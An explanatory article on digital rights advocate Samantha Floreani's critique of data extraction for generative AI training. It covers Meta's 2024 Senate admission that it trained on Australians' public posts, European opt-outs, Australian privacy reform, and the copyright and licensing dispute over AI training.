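# Samantha Floreani on data extraction, consent and the training of generative AI

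## Floreani's argument that AI rests on extracted data

Samantha Floreani is a digital rights advocate and writer based in Naarm, the Aboriginal name for Melbourne. They led policy work at Digital Rights Watch, an Australian charity that has campaigned for human rights in digital life since 2016, and then became a doctoral researcher at Monash University. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from very large collections of existing material. Floreani argues that these systems depend on data extraction, in which companies take data from people or their work for their own gain, usually without asking or paying. Floreani sees this as a continuation of the economy that the big advertising platforms had built before ChatGPT appeared.

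Floreani came to AI from privacy work. The profile *Samantha Floreani* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists earlier jobs at the consultancy Salinger Privacy and the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, and a seat on the board of the Australian Privacy Foundation. They also ran programs at Code Like a Girl, which teaches technology skills to women and non-binary people. Their essays have appeared in Overland, the Guardian and Meanjin, according to the *Kill Your Darlings* author page *Samantha Floreani*.

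Floreani's doctoral thesis, hosted by the ADM+S Centre, which researches automated decision-making, is titled "The political economy of real estate technologies and housing injustice in Australia" and supervised by Mark Andrejevic and Jathan Sadowski (ADM+S Centre, *Samantha Floreani*). Floreani's interest in housing goes back further, as they were already the contact person for Digital Rights Watch's *Submission Inquiry into Renting and Housing Affordability in Victoria* (2023). For the thesis, they set out to interview renters for about an hour each while the renters demonstrated an app or website they had used (ADM+S Centre, *How is rental tech changing the way we rent?*, 2025). In an article on the same market, Floreani and Sadowski write of companies accumulating "data rents", roughly the income a firm gets from controlling data, as a landlord gets rent from controlling a flat. The research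 is still about who collects data and who profits from it, though its subject has moved from AI to rental apps.

### How a model uses its training data

A generative model starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful values. To train one that writes, developers run text through it, have it predict each next word or piece of a word, and measure how far the prediction is from what the human author wrote. They then adjust the numbers slightly to improve similar predictions, and a computer repeats this an enormous number of times. Many image generators learn by a related method, in which developers add visual noise to captioned pictures and the model learns to remove it. After training, the model responds to a user's request by computing an output from the patterns in its numbers, rather than looking up the answer in a stored library. It can still sometimes reproduce a passage or a personal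 detail from its training data, which is the text, images and other material it learned from.

A model learns very little from any single example, so developers want many. Rare facts, minor languages and unusual styles appear in only a small share of documents, and a model picks up more of them from a larger and more varied collection. The cheapest large collection is the public web. Atkinson (2025), in *Putting GenAI on Notice*, argues that a sufficiently useful training set requires scraping most public websites. Scraping uses small programs to visit and copy web pages in bulk, and site owners have few effective ways to block them. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *Digital Fools Gold*, names LinkedIn, Facebook and Instagram among the sources. The law review article *The Great Scrape* says that much of the data collected is personal information, and that scraping conflicts with nearly all the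 key principles of privacy law, including consent. It also acknowledges that scraping makes web search, archives and useful research possible.

### Surveillance capitalism, consent and opt-out

The scholar Shoshana Zuboff uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for an economy that treats human experience as free raw material for prediction and sale. A social network, the usual example, records what its users do, uses those records to predict what they will click on or buy, and sells advertisers the chance to act on the predictions. Users pay no money, and most have only a vague idea of what the company keeps.

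Under an opt-in rule, a company may use a person's data only if that person has agreed beforehand. Under an opt-out rule, it may use the data unless the person objects. People who object in time get the same result under either rule, so the difference affects those who do nothing, which is nearly everyone when billions of posts are involved. When Meta planned to train on Europeans' public posts in 2024, the campaign group Noyb complained that the system was not opt-in and that people could not remove their content after training, as reported in Information Age's *Meta already using Australian Facebook, Instagram posts to train*. Europeans did have a "right to object" form, which Australian law did not require, as an expert noted in RMIT's *Facebook admits to data scraping Australian accounts, despite previous denials*. Meta admitted to Australian lawmakers that it would offer Australians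 an opt-out only if regulation forced it to, according to Lazzaro (2024), in *Australian lawmakers force Meta to admit only regulation will force it to*.

### The argument, step by step

Floreani has not set the argument out in one place, so it has to be assembled from texts of differing authorship. Floreani signed a July 2024 essay in the magazine Kill Your Darlings and an August 2023 blog post on Digital Rights Watch's website. The post summarises "our current position", so it gives the organisation's view. The fullest statements are two Digital Rights Watch submissions to government: *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2023) and *Submission to the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), which went to a Senate inquiry. Neither names an individual author, and both speak for the organisation. Floreani very likely had a large part in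 writing them, and is listed as the contact in both, as program lead in the first and head of policy in the second.

1. AI needs data in bulk. Popular AI techniques work by taking in an enormous amount of data, finding patterns in it and making predictions from them, writes Floreani, in *Homesick for Another Internet*, the 2024 essay. The blog post, by Floreani (2023), in *Submission*, turns this into a point about policy: since so much of AI relies on huge amounts of data, some of it personal, privacy law is a necessary part of AI law. Digital Rights Watch adds a qualification, that not every use of AI handles personal information.

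2. The data comes from people whom nobody asked. Here the argument leans almost wholly on the organisation. Digital Rights Watch uses the term "data extractivism" and complains that the people whose data companies harvest too often have no say over how, or for what purpose, the companies use it. The mechanism it describes is secondary use. A company collects information for one purpose, and the information later goes into an AI system for another, in many cases by way of data brokers, firms that compile and sell personal records. In 2024 Digital Rights Watch added that there is nothing artificial about training data, because it comes from real people and concerns them.

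3. The business model is that of the advertising platforms. Digital Rights Watch maintains that the AI industry benefits "in many ways" from a decade of invasive data harvesting under surveillance capitalism. Floreani supplies the history in the essay: the internet passed from a military project to a government-led network for academics and then to private companies, which charged for access and went on to make money from what people did online. This is a claim about inheritance. Many of the same companies hold the same stores of data and have kept the habit of treating them as their own. It is a narrower claim than saying that a chatbot earns its money as a social network does, which none of these texts tries to show.

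4. The gains go to a few companies. Firms that spent years accumulating personal information under light regulation now have a "data advantage", in the words of Digital Rights Watch, which relies for this on a 2023 report by the AI Now Institute, an American research group. Floreani warns in the blog post that the AI boom is consolidating power in a handful of companies, and that these companies may capture the regulators meant to restrain them. The data advantage is plausible for a firm that owns a social network. It explains less about developers that began without one and scraped the public web, where a newcomer can copy much the same pages as Google.

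5. Law must therefore limit collection. "By regulating the data, we regulate the fuel" of the AI industry, argues Digital Rights Watch. Its example is Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business: in May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed an order to stop Ring from profiting from data that it had collected unlawfully. A rule of that kind reaches an AI product without mentioning AI, because the company loses the use of what it should not have taken.

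Australia's 2015 metadata retention scheme helps to explain why Floreani wants to limit data collection itself rather than rely on promises about use. Floreani (2023) discusses the scheme, which requires telecommunications companies to keep records of their customers' communications, in *The rhetoric used to harm your digital rights*, an essay for the magazine Overland. The government defended it as a measure against terrorism and other serious crimes. By 2016 more than sixty agencies had applied for access, including local councils chasing fines, and by 2023 officials were using metadata to check the relationship status of people on welfare. The essay doesn't discuss AI training, and the collector is a state, not a company, but it gives dates and numbers for the same shift from one purpose to another that Digital Rights Watch objects to in AI.

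The rental research proposes a similar remedy. Maalsen, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of tenant data collection in housing*, a report with Floreani among its eleven authors, found that application platforms routinely gather details of renters' identities, incomes, rental histories and lifestyles, and that companies can share and repurpose them in ways not possible before. Australia's federal Privacy Act 1988 exempts small businesses, so it does not cover many of the estate agencies and platforms. The report suggests ending that exemption and tightening what counts as "reasonable" collection. Consent seems unlikely to protect renters much in this market, because a renter who declines the form may well lose the flat.

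### Stolen art and the politics of refusal

In the 2024 essay, Floreani is more concerned with culture than with privacy. They start from the fashion for early web design and ask why people miss an internet that was, as they concede, whiter and richer than today's. They answer that the early web stood for a future that might have gone differently. They borrow the philosopher Franco Berardi's phrase "the slow cancellation of the future" and the critic Mark Fisher's complaint that culture now recycles itself. Floreani sees AI as a means of this recycling, because a system that predicts from past data will tend to reproduce the past. Their examples are recruitment tools that disadvantage women, facial recognition that repeats racist bias and, in the arts, "mundane amalgamations of stolen art".

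Floreani uses "stolen" as a moral term. They do not argue that training breaches copyright, which is a separate dispute, or discuss whether artists might license their work. Licensing would not resolve the complaint that generative AI averages what already exists, because it would still do so after every artist had agreed and been paid. Floreani therefore makes two objections, one to taking the data and one to what the AI produces, and only the first is about consent. Floreani also writes that ChatGPT "could never" do the imaginative work that political change needs, but offers no evidence that it never could, and the argument about data does not depend on this claim.

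Floreani recommends "a politics of refusal", by which they mean closely examining the political economy of technology and deciding when to say no. They rule out private withdrawal, and treat the commune without networked devices that opens the essay as a fantasy. Their model is the Luddites, the English textile workers of the early 1800s, who in Floreani's account opposed the use of machines for exploitation and private profit but did not object to technology itself. Refusal in this sense is collective, and involves much more than a form that lets individual users opt out of having their posts used.

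Neither this essay nor the blog post deals with scraping, Meta's use of its users' posts, or opt-outs from training. The argument relies on Digital Rights Watch's documents for the claim that companies take personal data without asking, and for details of what the law should do about it.

### What Digital Rights Watch asked for

The two submissions share much of their text, but their recommendations changed in the ten months between them. In the table, automated decisions are those that software makes wholly or partly. One-to-one facial recognition checks a face against one stored image, and one-to-many recognition checks it against many.

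| Matter | July 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | A federal Human Rights Act and a Charter of Digital Rights and Principles | The same |
| Privacy | Comprehensive reform of the Privacy Act | The same |
| Automated decisions | Rights to opt out, to seek a review and to get a plain explanation | The same, with a right to redress and a ban on unfair treatment by an AI system |
| AI law | A dedicated law in line with the EU's AI Act; a better risk framework with a prohibited category | A model built on human rights, with minor industry input; no self-assessment of risk by industry; no blanket exemption for national security; bans or tight limits on the EU's high-risk uses and others |
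| Institutions | A joint parliamentary committee on digital affairs | A new regulator that can demand information, order retraining and restrain uses |
| Facial recognition | Strict limits on one-to-one systems; a ban on one-to-many systems for real-time or mass surveillance | No separate recommendation, though the text urges a ban on the product of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company |

Digital Rights Watch changed its position most on Europe. In 2023 it wanted Australia to adopt its own version of the EU's approach, but by 2024 it called the European results mixed. It objected that the EU let companies judge the risk level of their own products, and that generative models were left out of the high-risk class because so many of their uses are harmless.

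Neither list includes a right to keep one's data out of training. Digital Rights Watch recommends an opt-out from automated decisions, which would help someone refused a loan by software but not someone whose photographs are in a training set. The nearest proposals are in the body of the submissions. Both suggest making developers declare their models' data sources, and in 2024 Digital Rights Watch asked the senators to consider powers to order retraining where a system's data has a tainted origin. Anything like consent to training would have to come through a reformed Privacy Act. Most of the harms documented in the submissions also come from systems that score or identify people, such as COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending, and Robodebt, the Australian government's automated debt scheme. These harms are strong evidence about automated decisions but bear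 only indirectly on chatbots and image generators.

Both submissions are dismissive of existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Digital Rights Watch urged the department not to be distracted by "longtermist hype, fearmongering and speculative fiction" (longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now). It reasoned that AI is already doing harm, and that alarm about the distant future, like enthusiasm, serves companies that want wide adoption and little regulation. Floreani repeats the position in the blog post, with "so-called" in front of "existential threats". But who profits from a warning has no bearing on whether it is true, and on that question the submissions do little more than cite two magazine articles. The argument about data does not depend on the answer, since a person who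 thinks the extreme risks are real could still want companies to ask permission before taking data.

Neither Floreani nor Digital Rights Watch opposes AI as such. Both submissions accept that AI may do "immense public good" in medical science and the early detection of disease, and Digital Rights Watch denies that strong regulation threatens such innovation. Maalsen and colleagues credit rental technology with speeding up applications and, in social housing, helping to identify the tenants in greatest need. Floreani's thesis, too, is partly a search for technology that might make housing less unjust. But a system that detects disease early also learns from large numbers of people's very private records. The submissions do not explain how the rules on collection should treat such a system.

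## Meta's evidence to the Senate and the right to refuse

On 11 September 2024, executives from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, appeared before the Australian Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which had received Digital Rights Watch's second submission in May. They confirmed that Meta trains its generative AI on Australians' public posts and gives Australians no way to opt out. The hearing provided a specific example of Floreani's general complaint that AI companies take data without asking, and one that could be assessed against the law.

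### The hearing

Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy policy director, at first denied that the company had trained its AI on Australians' posts going back to 2007. "We have not done that," she told Tony Sheldon, the Labor senator who chaired the committee, according to Evans (2024) in *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts*, a report for the national broadcaster, the ABC. But she answered "Correct" when Greens senator David Shoebridge said that, unless people had consciously set their posts to private, Meta had decided to scrape the photos and text of every public post on Facebook or Instagram since 2007.

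The denial is hard to explain, because Meta had disclosed the practice a year earlier. When it launched its AI assistant in September 2023, it announced that it had trained the underlying models partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos, but not on private posts or messages. Press reports in 2024 nevertheless said that Meta started using Australian content only in late June of that year. Information Age's *Meta grilled over Australian posts used to train AI* points out that the evidence contradicted that date. The oldest posts date from 2007, but nobody suggested that Meta had been training generative AI since then.

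Claybaugh told the senators that Meta did not use accounts belonging to people under 18. When Sheldon asked about public photos of his children on his own account, she acknowledged that Meta would use those. She could not say whether Meta had used older posts from adults who had opened their accounts as children. Someone who joined Facebook at 14 in 2009 was 29 by the time of the hearing and could have had several years of teenage posts on their account.

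Shoebridge gave the example of a mother who posts a picture of her child to celebrate a milestone. "That mum didn't give Meta permission to learn from her child," he said, as quoted in the South Western Times' *Meta executives confirm tech giant scraping public data since 2007*. Claybaugh replied that Meta had a "layered approach" to mitigation and that its AI could not "spit out" personal data. That is a strong claim, because the technology sometimes does reproduce details from its training data. Claybaugh was also responding to a worry about leaks, but Shoebridge had complained about permission, and his complaint would stand even if no model ever reproduced the child's face.

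The Australian Senate's final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), is scathing about Meta, Google and Amazon, accusing them of evading questions about personal information and their own users' data. It also lists "the non-consensual scraping of personal and private information" among the risks of large general-purpose models. The word "private" goes further than Claybaugh's evidence, which concerned public posts. The committee recommended that a new AI law treat such models as high-risk, so that their developers would face stricter rules on testing, transparency and accountability. Users would learn more about the training under those rules, but they would not gain a right to refuse it.

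### Meta's defence

Meta had a stronger case than the headlines suggested. Any stranger could already read or copy the posts it used, or find them through a search engine. Users who objected could make their posts private, and Meta said it did not use private posts. Its privacy policy described the training. Claybaugh added that a powerful and flexible AI tool needs a lot of data, and that more data makes the product safer and less biased. One of the executives called it "incredibly helpful to have a lot of data from Australians", according to InDaily Queensland's *Facebook, Instagram admit they've been stealing Aussie content to 'train AI tools'* (2024). This argument has some merit, since a model trained on few Australian posts would probably be less accurate about Australian speech and places.

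Claybaugh said that Meta offered Europeans an opt-out because of an unresolved question about how European privacy law applies to AI training, and that Australia had no equivalent rule. Multinational companies commonly give customers in each country what its law requires. Shoebridge in effect agreed that the difference in law was the cause. He told the ABC that Australians' data would have had the same protection if Australia had had the same laws, and he blamed the government for not passing them.

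The case is weakest for old posts. A person who posted a holiday album in 2007 agreed to let people look at it. Today's kinds of chatbots and image generators did not exist, so no notice could have described this use and no user could have considered it. Not every public post reflected a decision to publish to the world, either, because for several years Facebook made "public" the default audience for most new users. It changed the default to "friends" in 2014.

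The privacy policy doesn't fix this. Brookes reports in *Meta admits scraping Australian users' posts to train AI* that the policy runs to 20,000 words and that Meta's representatives accepted that users were not reading it. Reading it at an ordinary speed would take about 80 minutes. Even a diligent reader could not have found the passage on AI until Meta added it, long after the earliest posts. In *Facebook and Instagram are using your posts to train generative AI*, Consumer NZ could not establish when the policy had changed.

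Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT University, compared Meta's scraping with search engines in comments to Brookes. Search engines also copy public pages without asking, but site owners have been happy with that because search brings them visitors. McKay doubted that Australians had received any such benefit from Meta's scraping, which they had not known about. Facebook and the AI assistant are free, but users could accept them in exchange for their data only if they knew about the exchange, and the children in the photographs are not party to it.

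Meta's argument seems reasonable for an adult who knew about the training and kept posting publicly after September 2023. The argument gets weaker as the posts get older.

### What Europeans could do

In early June 2024 Meta notified European users that it would train on their public posts unless they opted out by 26 June. The Irish and British data protection regulators asked it to allow more time, according to RMIT, and Meta paused the plan that month. On 13 September, two days after the Senate hearing, Meta announced that it would go ahead in Britain, with in-app notifications, a simpler route to an objection form and more time to object. Britain's regulator said it had not approved the plan but would monitor it, according to Which?'s *Facebook and Instagram plans to use UK posts to train AI models*.

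In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national regulators, advised that developers can sometimes train on personal data without consent by relying on "legitimate interests", a legal ground in the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company that uses this ground must have a lawful aim and need the data to achieve it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its interest. Those people may also object.

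Meta announced in April 2025 that it would resume, and it began training on EU users' posts on 27 May. The Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, did not stop it. The commission noted that Meta had improved its notices, made the objection form easier to use and given people more time, and it required a report on how well the safeguards worked. On 23 May the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer association's request for an injunction, finding on a summary examination that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. Because the court ruled in urgent proceedings, another court could still disagree after a full trial.

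Europeans therefore have an opt-out. Meta told them what it would do and gave them a form. It never asked for their consent, although Evans describes them as able to "refuse consent". Europe also falls short of the standard of asking first, though by less.

Suppose a mother in Sydney and an aunt in Dublin each posted the same public photo in 2012, of a girl on her first day at school. Both accounts belong to adults, so Meta's exclusion of under-18s does not apply to either copy. The aunt receives a notice in spring 2025. If she fills in the objection form before training starts, Meta leaves her posts out of training, though her photo stays public. If she overlooks the notice, Meta can use the photo, and an objection a year later would affect only later training, because a finished model holds no separate copy that Meta could remove.

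According to Meta's evidence in 2024, the mother had no form she could use to refuse. She could delete the photo or restrict it to friends, which would also hide it from distant relatives and old classmates who might have come across it. She would have to give up her public audience to refuse, while the aunt would not have to. Neither deleting nor restricting the photo would undo any training that had already taken place.

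The aunt's objection is also incomplete, because it covers only her account and the identical photo is still on the mother's. McKay raised a similar problem with Brookes at the time, saying that Meta may have breached European law if it used photos of Europeans that Australians had posted.

### What Australian law already required

Claybaugh was right that no Australian law gave users an opt-out from AI training, but the training could still have been unlawful. The Privacy Act has no general exemption for public personal information, and it restricts what an organisation may do with information it already holds.

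An organisation may collect personal information only if it reasonably needs it for its functions, and only by lawful and fair means. It generally needs consent to collect sensitive information, such as a person's health, religion or political opinions. It also needs consent to use information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, unless an exception applies. The relevant exception covers a use that the person would reasonably expect and that is related to the original purpose (directly related, if the information is sensitive). Meta collected the 2007 posts to show them to other users. Whether it could train on them without consent depends largely on what the people who wrote them would reasonably have expected.

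The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, published guidance on this in October 2024, a few weeks after the hearing. The regulator warned developers not to assume that they may train on data just because it is publicly available. It told companies that want to use information they already hold to pay particular attention to what people expected when the company collected it. It said that a developer who cannot clearly show that people expected the new use should seek their consent or offer them a meaningful chance to opt out.

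On that reading, Meta's position on the oldest posts looks weak, and the existing Act comes close to requiring an opt-out. But guidance does not bind a court. Meta could argue that building new features is related to running a social network and, less convincingly, that people who post publicly expect strangers and companies to use what they see.

### The reforms since 2023

The proposals in the government's review of the Privacy Act, published in February 2023, included a right to object to the use of one's information and a right to have it erased. Digital Rights Watch welcomed both. Speaking as its program lead, Floreani (2023), in *Media Release*, called the existing rules "woefully inadequate" and hoped that the government would "stand their ground against tech and business lobbyists". Floreani also noted that many of the proposals had been around for almost a decade.

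That September the government agreed to 38 of the 116 proposals, agreed in principle to 68 and noted the other 10, according to the University of Sydney student newspaper Honi Soit (2023). Floreani told the paper that the reform was "still kind of theoretical" until a bill appeared. They supported the fair and reasonable test, under which an organisation's collection and use of personal information would have to be fair and reasonable even where the person had agreed, because it moves responsibility from the individual to the organisation. They called it "completely ludicrous" to expect individuals to make informed decisions in the present data economy. They compared relying on notices and consent to having people tick "I agree" before walking into a burning building, when people expect buildings to be safe.

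Floreani made these remarks about privacy law in general, a year before the hearing, but they are relevant to how to design a remedy for Meta's users. An objection form still leaves each person to notice the problem and act on it. Floreani wanted both individual rights, such as objection and erasure, and duties on companies to collect less and avoid harmful uses.

The first bill reached Parliament on 12 September 2024, the day after the hearing. The digital rights group Access Now (2024) welcomed it but asked for a clear path to the remaining reforms, so that it would not be "tokenistic". The bill became law that December. It gave people a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, which would be difficult to apply to a post the user had made public, and provided for a children's online privacy code. From 10 December 2026, organisations must also explain in their privacy policies how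 they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. The law did not include the fair and reasonable test or the right to object.

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, pushed the other way. Its interim report on data and digital technology proposed letting companies comply with the Privacy Act by meeting broad outcomes instead of detailed rules, and it advised against a right to erasure because of the cost to business. (Its proposal on copyright belongs to a separate dispute.)

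The government did not follow the advice on erasure. Its draft Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill, released on 31 August 2026, includes both the fair and reasonable test and a right to ask large digital platforms to erase personal information. Ford notes in *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms* that public commentary has concentrated on smart glasses, erasure and digital identity. The important details for AI training are in the Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper, *Privacy Reform* (2026).

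The test would require organisations to weigh seven factors, and several of them count against what Meta described to the Senate. A use does not become reasonably expected just because a privacy policy mentions it, and a long or unclear policy may not count as transparent. People do not have a genuine choice when the terms are "take it or leave it". A practice that poses a significant risk to individuals and mainly benefits the company is unlikely to be proportionate. Organisations would also have to treat a child's best interests as a primary consideration, which would matter for Sheldon's family photos.

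Other parts of the paper would help Meta. Privacy settings and opt-outs can support genuine choice. A clear connection with the company's activities weighs in its favour, and Meta's activities now plainly include AI. What people would expect depends partly on whether the information is public and how it became so. The organisation does not have to satisfy every factor, and the absence of choice does not by itself make a practice unfair. In a 2026 media release, *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland's office promised that companies would no longer be able to justify using information for purposes Australians would never expect. The paper is more cautious, since an unexpected use would weigh against a company but would not automatically be unlawful.

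The draft would loosen the rules on consent in two ways. It replaces the express requirement to get consent for unexpected or unrelated secondary uses with the fair and reasonable test. It also lets organisations collect sensitive information from a "publicly available document" without consent, provided the collection passes that test. The Attorney-General's Department says such a document may include a social media post. Someone who shares Floreani's view of consent could accept these changes because they put the burden on the company, but people who want companies to ask first would lose a requirement that now exists, at least formally.

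The right to erasure may also have limited effect on AI. It exempts cases where compliance is technically impossible or infeasible, and a developer would probably invoke that exemption for a model already trained on a post, even if it deleted the post itself. The department's summary of the draft lists no general right to object, so Australians would get an equivalent of the aunt's form only if Meta decided, or a regulator or court insisted, that fairness required one.

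Consultation closed on 18 September 2026, with the bill still "subject to further consideration by government", according to the Attorney-General's Department. By early December there was no sign that the government had introduced it to Parliament, and the older rules remain in force. It is unclear whether Meta has since offered Australians an objection form. No Australian statute expressly requires it to, and in 2024 the only control Claybaugh could point to was the privacy setting.

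## Creative work, copyright and payment

Writers and artists have a stronger legal position than Facebook's users. Australian privacy law gives people no general right to refuse a use of their information, but copyright law forbids copying a work unless the owner agrees or an exception applies. Since 2025, the Australian dispute has been about whether the government should relax this rule for AI developers and, if so, what they should pay.

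Copyright covers the way a work expresses something, but leaves anyone free to use the ideas and facts in it. It is also property, which the owner can sell or license. Privacy law protects the person the information is about, no matter who owns the document or picture.

A novelist can refuse to let a developer copy her published novel, or can name a price, but if she has sold the copyright to her publisher, the publisher decides. The Privacy Act hardly helps her, because a novel is not usually information about its author. Both copyright and the Privacy Act apply to the photo of the girl on her first day at school. Her mother took it and owns the copyright, but by joining Facebook she gave Meta a broad, free licence to use what she posts, so her copyright protects her much more against a stranger who scrapes the photo than against Meta. The girl has no copyright in a photo of herself, so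 she has only the Privacy Act, which gives her no simple way to say no.

### The argument for an exception

Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian, made the industry's case at the National Press Club on 30 July 2025 as chair of the Tech Council of Australia. He called Australia's copyright laws "outdated" and a barrier to companies that want to train or host models in the country, according to Open Forum's *Standing up to the AI steamroller* (2025). He asked for a text and data mining exception, which would let developers copy works for computer analysis, including AI training, without permission. Farquhar has also argued that a model's learning from works is different from copying an artist.

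That distinction has some merit, since nobody needs permission to learn from a novel. But copyright restricts copying, and a developer, unlike someone reading in a library, must make at least a temporary copy of the novel to train on it. Farquhar's point is therefore a reason to change the law, but it does little to show that training is lawful now.

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission asked for views on such an exception in its interim report. *(Un)Harnessing AI*, a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2025), quotes the report at length. The Commission borrowed its main principle from a 2013 report by the Australian Law Reform Commission, which had called text and data mining a "non-expressive" use because the computer takes information from the works, and copyright was never meant to protect information. The Productivity Commission added that the exception would not be a "blank cheque",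 since each use would still have to be fair. For research uses, the law already considers the effect on the market for the work when deciding whether a use is fair.

The Commission was more cautious than Farquhar about the benefits. Companies already train the large models overseas, partly on unlicensed works, and the Commission thought an exception was unlikely to affect whether Australians could use those models. It did not know whether training would move to Australia. It saw a clearer gain for smaller, specialised models that research institutions or medical technology firms might build locally. It forecast that AI as a whole would probably raise multifactor productivity by more than 2.3% over a decade, but it was still asking how much the exception itself would add.

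Events have since weakened half of Farquhar's claim about investment. Under the existing law, OpenAI signed on as the first major customer of a new Australian data centre in 2025, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made its first Australian data centre deal in September 2026. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) explains that Anthropic is expected to run its models there but not to train them. So copyright does not seem to stop companies from hosting models in Australia, though it may well stop them from training models there.

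The "non-expressive" argument fits some uses much better than others. A hospital researcher who mines thousands of journal articles for drug interactions wants the facts in them, but a company that trains a song generator wants the generator's output to sound like songs, and that output may compete with the songs in its training data. The Law Reform Commission wrote nine years before ChatGPT, so it had little reason to consider this second kind of use.

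### The argument against

Peter Garrett, the songwriter and former arts minister, said that big tech wanted to "strip mine" Australian intellectual property "and pay nothing", Open Forum reports. Lucy Hayward of the Australian Society of Authors told a rally at Parliament House in July 2026, "Copyright is simple. If you want to use someone's work, you need permission," according to ArtistDirect's *Australian Creatives Rally at Parliament House to Push AI Licensing Reforms* (2026). She accused the companies of offering "chump change".

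The Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance (MEAA), the union for journalists, actors and other media workers, runs a campaign called "Stop AI Theft". Its chief executive, Erin Madeley, describes AI companies' business model as "taking others' work and selling it as their own", and says they also take people's voices and faces (Global Voices, 2026). Copyright protects a recording, but not the sound of an actor's voice. Morrow (2026) points out in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity* that much First Nations cultural knowledge also falls outside copyright. Neither an unchanged Copyright Act nor a licensing scheme built on it would therefore protect that knowledge.

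MEAA's demands have been milder than its slogan. In July 2024 it asked the Senate's AI inquiry for compulsory compensation, public disclosure of training data, and a power to opt out of training. An opt-out is weaker than the rights copyright owners already have on paper, but it may be more useful to union members who cannot afford to sue or who, like many employees, own no copyright.

In an unsigned explainer from September 2025, Digital Rights Watch argues that AI companies are "strip-mining" Australian books, songs and artworks without consent, compensation or accountability, and that a copyright exception would legalise infringement on an industrial scale. It dismisses as a "shakedown" the warning that AI firms cannot afford to pay. It expects American companies to take most of the profit from AI, and Australian firms to gain mainly by replacing workers.

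The explainer's most practical point is that developers refuse to disclose their training data, so a novelist who suspects that a company copied her book may be unable to prove it. A right to refuse is of little use to an owner who cannot find out whether anyone has ignored it. The explainer is less careful elsewhere. Digital Rights Watch says that the exception would give developers "unrestricted access" to copyrighted works, though the Commission had proposed a fairness test. It adds that the change would entrench corporate surveillance, but an amendment to the Copyright Act would not change the Privacy Act. It also presents the European Union as a better model, although the EU has its own text and data mining exception, which its AI Act refers to, and creators there have to opt out. Digital Rights Watch admires the disclosure and the chance to refuse that Europe offers, so it may object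 less to exceptions as such than to one that offers neither.

Floreani's phrase "stolen art" and their concern for artists' livelihoods would both fit MEAA's campaign. But Floreani's 2024 essay predates this dispute and does not discuss licensing, who should set a fee, or whether an opt-out would be enough.

### The exception fails

Ministers rejected the idea quickly. The arts minister, Tony Burke, said in August 2025 that the government had "no plans, no intention, no appetite" to weaken copyright on the basis of the Commission's draft. The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, formally ruled out the exception on 26 October in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*. In the same announcement, she asked an advisory group to consider whether Australia needed a new paid system of collective licensing for AI or should leave licensing voluntary. In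 collective licensing, an organisation such as a music rights society grants permission on behalf of many owners and shares out the fees. The group was also to consider a small claims forum, where owners could pursue minor infringements cheaply.

The Productivity Commission retreated from the exception in December and did not recommend it in its final report. According to Copyright Agency's *Productivity Commission reports released* (2025), the report advised the government to spend three years monitoring the licensing market for material on the open web, creators' royalty incomes and the limits that overseas courts set.

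### Training overseas

Creators had won, but most were no better off. As the Commission had noted, Australian copyright law applies only to copying that takes place in Australia. If a company copies the novel onto servers in California and trains a model there, it does not infringe the Australian Act, however strict that Act is, and Australians can then use the finished model. The novelist would probably have a claim in Australia if a chatbot reproduced a long passage of her book for a reader in Sydney. But for the training itself, she would have to sue in the United States under American law, even if Australia had a small claims forum.

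American law allows any use that a court finds fair, and the courts have not settled whether AI training qualifies. *No free pass for AI*, by the law firm Hamilton Locke, described the scope of fair use in American courts as still "highly contested" in July 2026. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic had not breached copyright by training on books, and compared the process to a "reader aspiring to be a writer", as Open Forum reports. The ruling did not excuse the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept, and the company then moved to settle the authors' class action. Digital Rights Watch takes the settlement as a sign that AI companies know their conduct is illegal. That goes too far, because Anthropic had won on the training itself. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, did better than most in its own case, and Digital Rights Watch says this is because it could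 prove that the material was its own.

The music rights body APRA AMCOS complains that none of the big AI platforms has sought a licence for copyright works in Australia over the past four years, and treats this as something the companies need to explain. A likely reason is that they don't need an Australian licence if they train elsewhere. The unchanged law gives creators some leverage over a company that wants to train in Australia, but they have to find one willing to pay to do so.

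### Licensing proposals in 2026

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia AI copyright fight* that by the middle of 2026 AI firms including Anthropic were offering billions of dollars in data centres in return for a copyright carve-out, and that the governing Labor Party was split. Hamilton Locke says that Anthropic had not sought an exemption, and had instead complained about the difficulty of finding and licensing work from large numbers of small rights holders. The two accounts may be closer than they look, because a scheme that licensed work without its owners' agreement would solve Anthropic's problem and would not have to be called an exemption.

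Prime Minister Anthony Albanese seemed to rule that out too. In a speech on 15 July, he said no company should use Australian work to train AI "without the artist's control", including control over the price, and he called anything less "theft". But when an ABC radio interviewer asked whether the law would have to change, since it hadn't stopped the companies so far, he said only that the government would examine this (Prime Minister of Australia, *Radio interview*).

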